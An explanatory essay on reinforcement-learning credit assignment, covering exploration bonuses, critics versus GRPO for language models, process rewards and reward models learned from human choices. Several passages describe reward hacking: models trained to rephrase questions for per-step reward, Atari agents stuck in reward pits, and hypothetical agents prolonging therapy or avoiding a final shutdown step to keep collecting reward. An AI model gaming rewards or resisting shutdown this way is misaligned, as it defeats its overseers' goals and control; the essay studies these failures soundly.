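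In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, the first points usually come from picking up a key. The player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, get down to the floor, avoid a rolling skull and climb up to the key, and can lose a life by making one mistake. Random actions almost never complete this sequence. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. It played many Atari games at a human level, but its average score in Montezuma's Revenge was 0, while a professional tester scored 4,367. Better value learning and planning do not help if the program never gets a first reward, and MuZero also scored 0 in the game.

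Progress came from methods that made agents explore. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a bonus for screens that a statistical model rated as unfamiliar. Their agent reached 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus reached two.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a different measure of novelty in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is high on unfamiliar screens and falls with repeated visits, so it can serve as a bonus. Their agent averaged about 8,000 points, more than a typical human player.

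This agent's critic estimates two values, one for future game points with a discount factor of 0.999 and one for future bonuses with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight with the first factor and almost none with the second. The bonuses give the critic something to predict before the agent has scored any points. A familiar corridor can have a high value even though the agent earns almost no bonus there, because it leads to an unexplored room.

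Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues described in *First return, then explore* (2021), could find rewards without value estimates. It stores the situations it has reached, restores a promising one and takes random actions from there. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second stage trains a neural network to follow such routes even when the game varies slightly. The trained agents averaged more than 43,000 points. The main difficulty in this game was therefore reaching rewards, which an agent could do by remembering where it had been.

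### DreamerV3 and the diamond in Minecraft

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025) that DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Collecting a diamond usually takes a player many minutes and requires a long series of tools. All the DreamerV3 agents trained on the task found a diamond within 100 million steps.

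In each episode, the agent received a reward of +1 the first time it reached each of twelve milestones: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also received a small penalty for losing health and an equally small reward for regaining it. The researchers made blocks break faster than in the normal game, which shortened the sequence of actions.

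An episode could last 36,000 steps, or half an hour of play, and the agent could earn at most 12 points from milestones. These rewards were sparse, but they came at stages on the way to the diamond, so DreamerV3 did not have to learn the whole route from the last reward alone. Between milestones, it had to rely on its value estimates. For example, a stone pickaxe takes three pieces of cobblestone and a furnace takes eight, but only the first piece earned a reward. The other ten were worth collecting only for what the agent could make with them. Likewise, an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, and only the first earned a reward.

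DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains an actor and a critic on sequences that the model generates. Each sequence is only about 15 steps long, less than a second of play. Most milestones are much further away, so the actor learns about them mainly through the critic's value estimate at the end of the sequence.

The agents that found diamonds all had a critic, so the diamond result does not measure how much the critic contributed. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues tested the critic's contribution more directly in *Dream to Control* (2020), using the first version of Dreamer on simulated movement tasks. They trained some agents to maximise only the rewards within each imagined sequence, with no value estimate for what came afterwards. These agents' performance depended strongly on sequence length, while agents with a value estimate did well even with short sequences.

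## Language models rewarded only for the final answer

Like AlphaGo, a language model learning to solve maths problems makes a long series of choices and then receives a single reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each choice is a token, which is a word or word fragment, and an answer can contain thousands of them. One popular training method estimates the value of every partial answer, but a method that doesn't estimate these values has largely replaced it in recent practice.

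### Text generation as a decision process

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, set up the problem in the usual way. The state is the question plus the text so far, and an action adds one token to it. Every token but the last has a reward of 0, and the last has a reward of 1 if the answer is correct. Since every answer ends, γ can be 1, and the return is simply the final reward. The value of a partial answer is therefore a probability:

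V(s) = the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with a correct answer

The value of a half-finished solution depends on the policy, so the same solution could have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one.

Adding a token leads to exactly one new state, s′, and any token before the last has no reward. Its action value is therefore V(s′), and its advantage is:

A(s,a) = V(s′) − V(s)

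In words, a token's advantage is the amount by which it changes the chance of success.

Researchers can estimate these probabilities by having the model finish the same partial answer many times and counting the correct results. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 128 continuations from each of several points in an answer. In one example, the model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 in one case, then claimed that the only solution was x = 0, although sin² x is also zero at other multiples of π. Between the two statements, the estimated chance of a correct final answer fell by 0.992, from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A critic trained in the standard way predicted a rise of 0.036.

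### From a critic's estimates to credit for each token

Sampling that many continuations throughout training would take a lot of compute. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead trains a critic, usually another language model, to estimate the value at every token. The critic learns from final rewards, so when an answer is wrong, the critic's training target is 0 at every token, even where the work so far was good. To learn that a good opening has a value of 0.8, the critic must train on many similar openings, about 80% of which lead to correct answers.

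PPO turns the estimates into credit by combining TD errors, which here are mostly differences between successive estimates:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the TD error at token t, and λ sets the weight of later errors. At λ = 0, a token's credit is the change in estimated value when the model adds it. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave R − V(s), the final reward minus the value estimated before the model adds the token.

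Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem, and one of its wrong answers has four parts. Treating each part as a single action, and assuming a perfect critic, the credits are:

| Part of the answer | Chance of success afterwards | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Makes a useful step | 0.8 | +0.55 | −0.25 |
| Makes a false claim | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
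| Gives a wrong final answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At λ = 1, the useful step gets negative credit because this particular answer failed. Across many answers that contain the step, it gets +0.75 in the 80% that succeed and −0.25 in the rest, which averages to +0.55. The λ = 1 credit is noisy but correct on average, while the λ = 0 credit is correct without averaging if the critic's estimates are accurate.

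If the critic had estimated a 0.84 chance of success after the false claim, the claim would get +0.04 at λ = 0 and −0.8 at λ = 1. The final answer would get −0.84 in both cases, so at λ = 1 it would be penalized slightly more than the false claim that caused it.

PPO then adjusts each token's probability according to its credit, as other actor-critic methods do, and limits each round of updates. In Wang and colleagues' version, the training objective stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved 20% in the desired direction.

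### GRPO and the same credit for every token

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares their rewards. Each answer's credit is:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. The correct answer gets a credit of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's credit. If the four-part answer above were one of the wrong ones, its useful step and its false claim would both get −0.58.

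GRPO still uses a rough value estimate. The group's average reward estimates the value of the state before the first token, and GRPO applies that one estimate to the whole answer.

GRPO became popular mainly because critics take a lot of memory and are hard to train. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model it evaluates. PPO keeps three sets of model weights in memory (the current policy, a fixed reference copy and the critic), while GRPO keeps two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Training the critic also takes memory, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, estimates that GRPO saves close to half of a run's memory in total. However, GRPO needs several answers per question.

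*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that a value function is difficult to train when only the last token has a reward, and that GRPO performs comparably without one. GRPO also saves half the memory, which makes it an easy choice, even though a well-trained value function would be useful.

### What uniform credit loses

GRPO can still teach the model to avoid the false claim, but only over many answers. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives every token in the example a credit of R − 0.25. Answers that make the false claim succeed 10% of the time, so the claim's average credit is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15. The average over all continuations from the same point is 0.8 − 0.25 = +0.55. The difference of 0.7 is exactly how much the false claim lowers the chance of success.

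In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much correct work uniform credit penalises. They examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. When a right and a wrong answer share an opening, GRPO encourages it in the right answer and discourages it in the wrong one.

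The researchers also tested whether the correct openings of wrong answers were worth keeping. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, they sampled 32 answers per problem, cut off each wrong answer before its first error and sampled 32 continuations from each opening. For eight problems, all the original answers were wrong but at least one opening led to a correct answer. Some of that success may come from the extra attempts, since 32 continuations from each of 32 openings gave the model 1,024 more tries at each of these problems.

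When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so GRPO learns nothing from the question. This is another case of the missing first reward. GRPO also learns nothing when every answer is correct, though this matters less. It cannot learn from a single answer per question either, because it has nothing to compare the answer with, whereas PPO can use its critic for the comparison.

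Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) that training without a critic can still carry information about value. Training adjusts a language model by passing a signal backwards through the network, including the connections through which later tokens draw on earlier ones, so credit for a later token also changes how the model processes earlier text. They prove that, in an idealised model with continuous actions, this signal equals, on average, the rate at which value changes with the model's internal state. For real models, which choose discrete tokens, they give only an approximation, which is more accurate when the model is nearly certain of each token.

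This may help explain why GRPO works as well as it does. The noise described above remains, though, because the useful step and the false claim still enter the calculation with the same credit.

### How well critics estimate success

Several studies in 2026 tested whether better critics could make value estimates worthwhile again. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary critics separately from the rest of training. They froze one policy, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the policy's chance of success from partial answers. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds and compared the predictions with the results of sampled continuations. The errors were similar at every size but varied sharply from seed to seed.

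Shan and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic does too little computation. It produces its estimate in a single pass through the network, but predicting whether a partial solution will succeed may require many sequential steps. They support this with results from complexity theory, but those results concern the hardest cases, and the experiment cannot rule out other causes, such as noisy training targets.

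Their alternative, GenAC, uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. They trained the critic partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (R − v)², where v is the critic's estimate and R is the final reward of the answer. The critic is therefore rewarded for accurately predicting another model's reward.

The researchers also asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, to estimate the same probabilities without further training:

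| Critic | Told little about the policy | Told its size and average reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| GenAC's trained critic | 0.058 | 0.051 |

The numbers are mean squared errors, so 0.164 corresponds to being off by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 was far more capable than the model it judged, but to estimate value, a critic has to both recognise a mistake and predict whether this particular model would detect it and recover. Judging correctness doesn't require that prediction, so a model that provides good rewards may still estimate values poorly.

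GenAC's better estimates improved training modestly. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC scored 51.9%, against 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for a version of PPO with an ordinary critic trained in advance. Each training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as in standard PPO. Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this, but they left optimizing the computation for later work.

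Wang and colleagues tested whether critics correctly predict if value rises or falls over the course of an answer. At each of five stages of training, they took 64 questions, sampled eight answers to each and estimated the true value at nine points in every answer, using about 5.9 million continuations in total. They then checked whether the critic's values and the sampled estimates moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. The standard PPO critic matched the direction of the estimates 50.34% of the time at the first stage, which is about chance level, and 45.91% at the last.

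Their replacement, TPPO, changes how the critic represents value. A standard critic makes a separate estimate at each position. TPPO's critic outputs a number for each token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. The design follows from Bayes' rule, which gives:

odds of success after a token = odds before it × (how likely the token is in answers that succeed / how likely it is in answers that fail)

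In the four-part answer, the odds start at 1 to 3. The useful step multiplies them by 12, giving 4 to 1, and the false claim then divides them by 36, giving 1 to 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. TPPO still trains only on final rewards, so its critic isn't guaranteed to learn the right number for each token.

In a test with the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction right 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for a standard critic trained with the same loss function. Yet models trained with the new critic scored much higher than those trained with PPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for one with 8 billion.

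A two-point improvement in direction seems too small to explain this, although the gap widened during full training, to between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four stages. The main experiments also used λ = 1, where credit is R − V(s), so the accuracy of each estimate matters as well as the changes between them. A standard PPO critic can output estimates below 0 or above 1, which reverse the sign of the credit. For example, an estimate of −0.05 gives a token in a wrong answer a credit of +0.05. TPPO's critic cannot output estimates outside that range. When Wang and colleagues gave a standard critic the same limits and loss function, it did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO. Keeping estimates in range therefore probably accounts for part of the gain.

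In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave the critic other answers to the same question, along with their rewards, as extra information. These examples indicate what a correct answer looks like and how the model tends to go wrong. The policy never receives them, so the trained policy can answer questions without them. In a small check on 16 answers, the extra information reduced the critic's squared error from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third of an answer, where prediction was hardest.

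They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 new answers and tested it on AIME 2025. With an ordinary critic, PPO scored 17.3% at λ = 0.99 and 11.5% at λ = 0, where credit depends almost entirely on the critic. With the new critic, it scored 16.6% at λ = 0.99 and 29.3% at λ = 0, so the better estimates helped only when training relied on them. GRPO scored 19.0%, but the comparison is uneven because the new critic had already learned from a large stored set of answers that GRPO did not use. Fine-tuning the model directly on the correct answers, including those in the stored set, gave only 13.0%, so the extra data alone does not explain the result.

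| Test | GRPO | PPO with an ordinary critic | PPO with the new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50.2% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Manvi and colleagues, 1.7 billion | 19.0% | 17.3% | 29.3% |

The rows use different benchmarks and training data. All three new critics beat GRPO and no ordinary critic clearly did, but the size of the gain is harder to judge. Shan's and Wang's groups both started from Qwen3-8B-Base and tested on MATH-500, where Shan's GRPO model scored 87.2% and Wang's TPPO model scored 85.4%. The two groups trained and tested under different conditions, but the comparison suggests that TPPO's large lead over GRPO came partly from a weak baseline. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

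### Four scores for a reasoning step

Another approach to late rewards is to score the steps of an answer directly. Researchers use the name "process reward model" for several different scores, some of which are values in the sense used here. For the four-part answer, they are:

| Part of the answer | Outcome | Correctness of the step | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | – | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
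| Makes a useful step | – | 1 | 0.8 | +0.55 |
| Makes a false claim | – | 0 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. It stands in for a direct check when the correct answer is unknown.

A process reward model in the strict sense judges whether each step is correct. Early ones learned from human labels, which are expensive. For formal proofs, software can judge the steps instead. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used the proof checker Lean to mark each step of a proof as sound or faulty. A sound step may still contribute nothing to the proof, just as restating a question is correct but doesn't help answer it.

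An estimate of eventual success is an action value, although many papers call it a process reward. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) replaces the usual method of sampling continuations with a measure of how much a step raises a model's probability for the correct answer compared with wrong ones. This cut the number of generated tokens by 98%. The paper evaluates the resulting models partly on how well they find the first incorrect step. That tests whether they can judge a step's correctness, although their training labels measure how much the step favours the correct answer.

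Progress is the change in the chance of success from one step to the next, which makes it an advantage. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains why progress can be more informative than the chance of success. Suppose a program keeps only the most promising of several partial answers. One starts with a high chance of success, and its next step lowers that chance by 0.05. Another starts with a lower chance, and its next step raises it by 0.20. Ranking by chance of success can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one, because the chance of success after a step also depends on everything before it.

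The difference between correctness and value is clearest for models that act on websites. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes the model away from the page where the comment belongs, but the login page, like the key room, has high value even though it gives no reward. A bad click also isn't "incorrect" in the way a false equation is, since the model can often press the back button.

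Xi and colleagues use the example to argue that a score should capture both progress and the chance of success, which they call "promise". An accurate estimate of the chance of success would already be high on the login page, so the example is mainly evidence against scores based on apparent closeness to the goal. Their experiments give better support for including progress. They trained a model to predict the chance of success and also penalised errors in the predicted change between steps. Removing that penalty lowered performance. On a simulated shopping site, a search guided by the full model succeeded in 76.0% of tasks, compared with 54.5% for a model that scored each step separately and 57.0% for one that scored outcomes. The test had only 100 tasks, but the gap is large.

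### Which scores change the goal of training

A critic's estimate and a process reward can be the same number, such as 0.8 after the useful step, and still have different effects. PPO at λ = 1 subtracts the estimate from the final reward. As with REINFORCE, this reduces noise without changing the average update, because the estimate is the same for every token the model could choose next. In symbols, with ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

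Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) V(s) = V(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Even a bad estimate therefore cancels out on average. Shan and colleagues conclude that value estimates resist reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the task.

Manvi and colleagues point out that this protection requires a critic that receives no information about the token the model is about to choose. When they gave a critic the finished answer and its reward, it learned to repeat the reward, which would make every credit R − R = 0 and leave the model nothing to learn from. The protection also weakens when λ is below 1, because credit then depends on changes in the critic's estimates, and errors in those estimates no longer cancel. These errors caused the drop to 11.5% with an ordinary critic at λ = 0.

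Subtracting the average reward in GRPO likewise reduces noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, but it does not change which answers to a question count as good.

An outcome reward model defines the goal of training, so its mistakes become part of that goal. Rewarding each correct step also changes the goal. If each correct step adds 0.2 and a correct final answer adds 1, a correct three-step solution gets 1.6, while a wrong answer with ten correct steps gets 2.

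Liu and colleagues avoid the incentive to add steps by using a process reward model only to find the first error. A wrong answer that starts correctly receives a single reward, α, so the model can still learn when every answer fails. In a simplified tree of reasoning steps, they prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the tree, instead of exponentially. However, the extra reward slightly changes the goal, because it can favor an approach that solves fewer problems. Suppose one approach solves 60% of problems and otherwise fails at the first step, while another solves 50% and otherwise fails after a correct start. The first earns an average of 0.6 and the second earns 0.5 + 0.5α, which is higher whenever α is above 0.2.

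The most direct way to mistake value for reward is to reward a model at every step with its estimated chance of success. If that estimate is 0.8 after a useful step, the model could restate the step five times and collect 0.8 each time. Setlur and colleagues observed something similar when they trained models with success estimates from a much stronger model, which could solve the problem from almost any starting point. The trained models learned only to rephrase the question.

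Progress is safer because the intermediate value estimates cancel when it is summed over an answer, leaving the final reward minus the estimated value of the question. If every step receives credit for all the progress that follows it, the best policy stays the same, as in potential-based shaping. The average update also stays the same in that case, so the extra score can at most reduce noise in the updates.

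Setlur and colleagues therefore give each step credit only for its own progress, and measure that progress with a different policy, the "prover". The credit for a step is:

Q(s,a) + α × (the prover's advantage for the step)

Here Q(s,a) is the chance that the model being trained succeeds, and α is a weight. If the prover were the model itself, the second term would only multiply the average update by 1 + α. With a different prover, the term can change the direction of the update. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the prover's advantages are −0.1 for A and +0.2 for B. With α = 1 the credits are 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours B, although A is currently better for the model. This can help the model explore steps it cannot yet exploit, but it can also mislead the model if the prover's strengths are too different from its own.

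The prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Setlur and colleagues often used a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If a step raises the model's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance for a prover with four attempts rises from 0.34 to 0.59, which makes the progress easier to detect. With 32 attempts, the chance rises only from 0.97 to more than 0.99, which makes the progress hard to detect.

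They tested this form of credit on Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the larger model, so the gain did not come from copying a stronger model.

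## Reward functions learned from people's choices

When a goal is hard to write down as a reward function, designers can train a reward model on people's choices instead. Marklund and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with an example in which Alice picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant observes. If Alice likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. But she may dislike them and eat them only for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would suit her better. Her choice fits both explanations, but eating vegetables is a terminal goal in the first and an instrumental goal in the second. A reward model that assigns reward to eating vegetables may therefore be treating value as reward.

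### What people compare when they choose

In the usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Each clip has a score, and the probability of picking clip A over clip B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The usual method scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it. If clips A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. The method then looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

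Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. For example, someone who cares only about winning at chess may still prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. Their "bootstrapped return" therefore adds a term for the final state:

score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's own estimate of value, which may be wrong.

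The two scores can favour different clips. Suppose one clip shows the agent going from Start to the snack room and another shows it going from Start to the key room. If only rewards count, the snack clip leads by 1 to 0, and a person would pick it 73% of the time. If the key room's discounted value is included, the key clip leads by 8.1 to 1, and the person would pick it more than 99.9% of the time. A learner that uses the usual method has to attribute this lead of 7.1 to reward alone. If it sets the reward for the snack at 1, it will set the reward for entering the key room at 8.1. An agent that could walk back to Start would then do best to go in and out of the key room forever, since a bonus of 1.9 for entering is enough to make this the best policy.

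### Average reward and relative value

Marklund and colleagues study the problem in a task with three states that never ends. The agent can stay or move:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Moving reaches the middle state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.
- In the middle state, the reward is −1. Moving leads to the goal state.
- In the goal state, the reward is a large number M. The agent always returns to the common state.

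Without discounting, rewards in an endless task can add up to infinity, so the paper ranks policies by average reward, the long-run reward per step. Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one in the goal state. Each round trip earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. Staying in the common state averages 0, and staying in the middle state averages −1, the worst possible.

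Relative value is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the best average, r*, from each one. It measures how much better or worse off the agent is for starting in a particular state. Its Bellman equation, which includes the current state's own reward, is:

V(s) = r(s) − r* + E[V(s′)]

For the common state, this gives V(common) = 0 − 0.186 + 0.01 V(middle) + 0.99 V(common). Rearranging gives V(middle) − V(common) = 0.186/0.01, or about 18.6. An agent in the middle state has avoided an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.186. The middle state is therefore a little like the key room, except that the agent receives a negative reward there.

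Suppose a learned reward function is correct for the other two states but gives x for the middle state. By this function, staying there earns x per step, and a round trip earns (x + 20)/102 per step, so staying is better whenever x exceeds 20/101, or about 0.198. The agent then stays in the middle state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, which is worse than doing nothing.

### From slight conflation to the worst policy

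Marklund and colleagues define conflation precisely. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals:

(1 − β) r + β V*

Here r is the true reward, V* is the relative value under the best policy, and β is above 0 and at most 1. A mixture with β = 0.1 is already enough to trap the agent:

| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Learned reward, β = 0.1 |
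|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The learned reward for the goal is nearly correct, but staying in the middle state now appears to earn 0.96 per step, compared with about 0.21 for a round trip. With these numbers, any β above about 0.061 has the same effect.

The paper's first theorem generalises this calculation. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the policy that maximises the learned reward earns a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², but these bounds are stricter than necessary. At β = 0.1 they require M above 900, although 20 is enough when ε is 0.01.

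The second theorem shows how learning from choices can produce conflation. It assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return and that each comparison shows two single moves from the same state. The comparisons must also connect all the states, directly or indirectly, and the data must be unlimited. Under these conditions, the usual method learns the value function plus a constant. Both moves start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out and only the values of the two final states affect the choice. In the example, the learned rewards are 0, 18.6 and 19.8, so staying in the middle state appears to earn 18.6 per step, about 50 times as much as a round trip.

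The third theorem combines these results. If people's values are correct, the learned reward function leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 in the example. Since the goal is worth pursuing only if M exceeds 1, the failure occurs in almost every case where it is worth pursuing. The failure doesn't depend on mistakes by the people choosing, who anticipate the future perfectly.

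With longer clips, more of each score comes from reward, and the learned function becomes some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this mixture to fail in the same way, but the second theorem doesn't cover it.

The failure also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9, the goal's 20 on the next step matters far more than the long wait afterwards. The middle state would then need a learned reward of about 2.2 to keep the agent there, which corresponds to a β of about 0.16.

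### Therapy and shutdown

The theorems about misalignment apply only to this one small environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that other environments are at risk if the agent cannot return often to high-reward states and can remain in states with high value but below-average reward.

One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute, and then builds up to longer periods. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI would get more reward by repeating the short exercises indefinitely.

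They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. Suppose the person's terminal goal is for the agent to switch itself off. Steps towards shutdown then have value, and a reward function that conflates reward with value gives reward for them. The agent may avoid the final step to keep collecting reward for the earlier ones. The more familiar concern is that an agent will stay on because it needs to be running to achieve some other goal, whereas here its reason to stay on would be the reward for approaching shutdown. No experiment supports this suggestion yet, and it applies only if the agent can repeat the early steps without completing the last one.

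### How people give feedback

The theorems matter in practice only if people's feedback reflects more than immediate reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a virtual dog-training task. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

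Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that would let a dog earn a net positive reward by going in circles. One six-move loop that went most of the way along the path and back through the garden earned +1.20 on average. Some people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while a group of similar size rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people stop rewarding the early steps of a task once a dog has learned it, using a dog programmed to improve over several simulated days. People reduced their rewards, but after seven perfect days they still gave about 0.43 for each correct step before the last. By then the six-move circuit no longer reliably earned more than zero. The researchers conclude that people use praise to communicate that a move was right, and expect the learner to understand it that way. An agent that maximises reward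 would instead treat the same praise as reward to accumulate. The participants rated single moves rather than choosing between clips, so the study supports the general concern but does not test the bootstrapped return.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using an expert player's demonstrations and a reward model learned from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In some runs, paid contractors made the comparisons. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still rewarded means to good outcomes. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular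 directions, which created "reward pits" where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get the key. Marklund and colleagues also highlight an agent from this study that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned function gave reward for being at the top of the ladder, which is easy to return to.

The ladder agent is weaker evidence about human anticipation than it looks. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the comparisons came from a program that used the true game score and had no expectations about the future. The lasting exploitation occurred when they trained a new agent on a frozen reward model. They took the frozen models from the best of several runs, which suggests that the models learned from the program's comparisons, since each experiment with human comparisons had only one run. If the ladder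 agent came from these tests, the more likely cause is that the reward model assigned reward to the wrong steps. A clip that contains a reward also contains the steps just before it, and a single judgement on the whole clip doesn't show which step earned the reward. The result still resembles confusing reward with value, because the model rewards the agent for being close to a reward.

Freezing the reward model made scores much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. When people or the program kept comparing new clips during training, the agent didn't keep exploiting the reward model, because the new comparisons marked that behavior as bad. The theorems assume a fixed reward function, so they don't account for this correction.

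### Advantage mistaken for reward

Mistaking the quantity behind people's choices for reward is less harmful if that quantity is advantage instead of value. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The usual method then estimates the advantage under the best policy and treats it as a reward.

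If the estimate is exact, it equals the reward function that shaping produces when the potential is the optimal value. The best policies therefore stay the same, and no loop can give a total reward above 0.

But estimates are rarely exact. Adding the same number to every learned reward doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length, so the choices don't determine where zero should be. If the estimated rewards around a loop of states add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that doesn't discount will repeat the loop forever. If every loop's total is negative, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds, comparing an agent that used the estimate as a reward with one that simply took the action with the highest estimated advantage. Performance differed in only 75 tests, and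 in 73 of them the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent did better. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each step after it, brought the estimates closer to the right level.

They conclude that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average. Marklund and colleagues summarize the study more harshly, stressing the poor results. But the average is weak evidence about the worst cases, and simulated people made all the choices. Ho and colleagues' participants behaved differently from these simulated people, giving clearly positive feedback for correct moves, where an exact advantage would be 0.

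### Reward models for language models

Knox and colleagues also offer an explanation of why this method has worked well for chatbots. Developers have usually trained a chatbot to maximise the reward for each reply on its own, which amounts to setting γ to 0 between replies. A learned advantage is then the right thing to maximise, even if the developers call it a reward.

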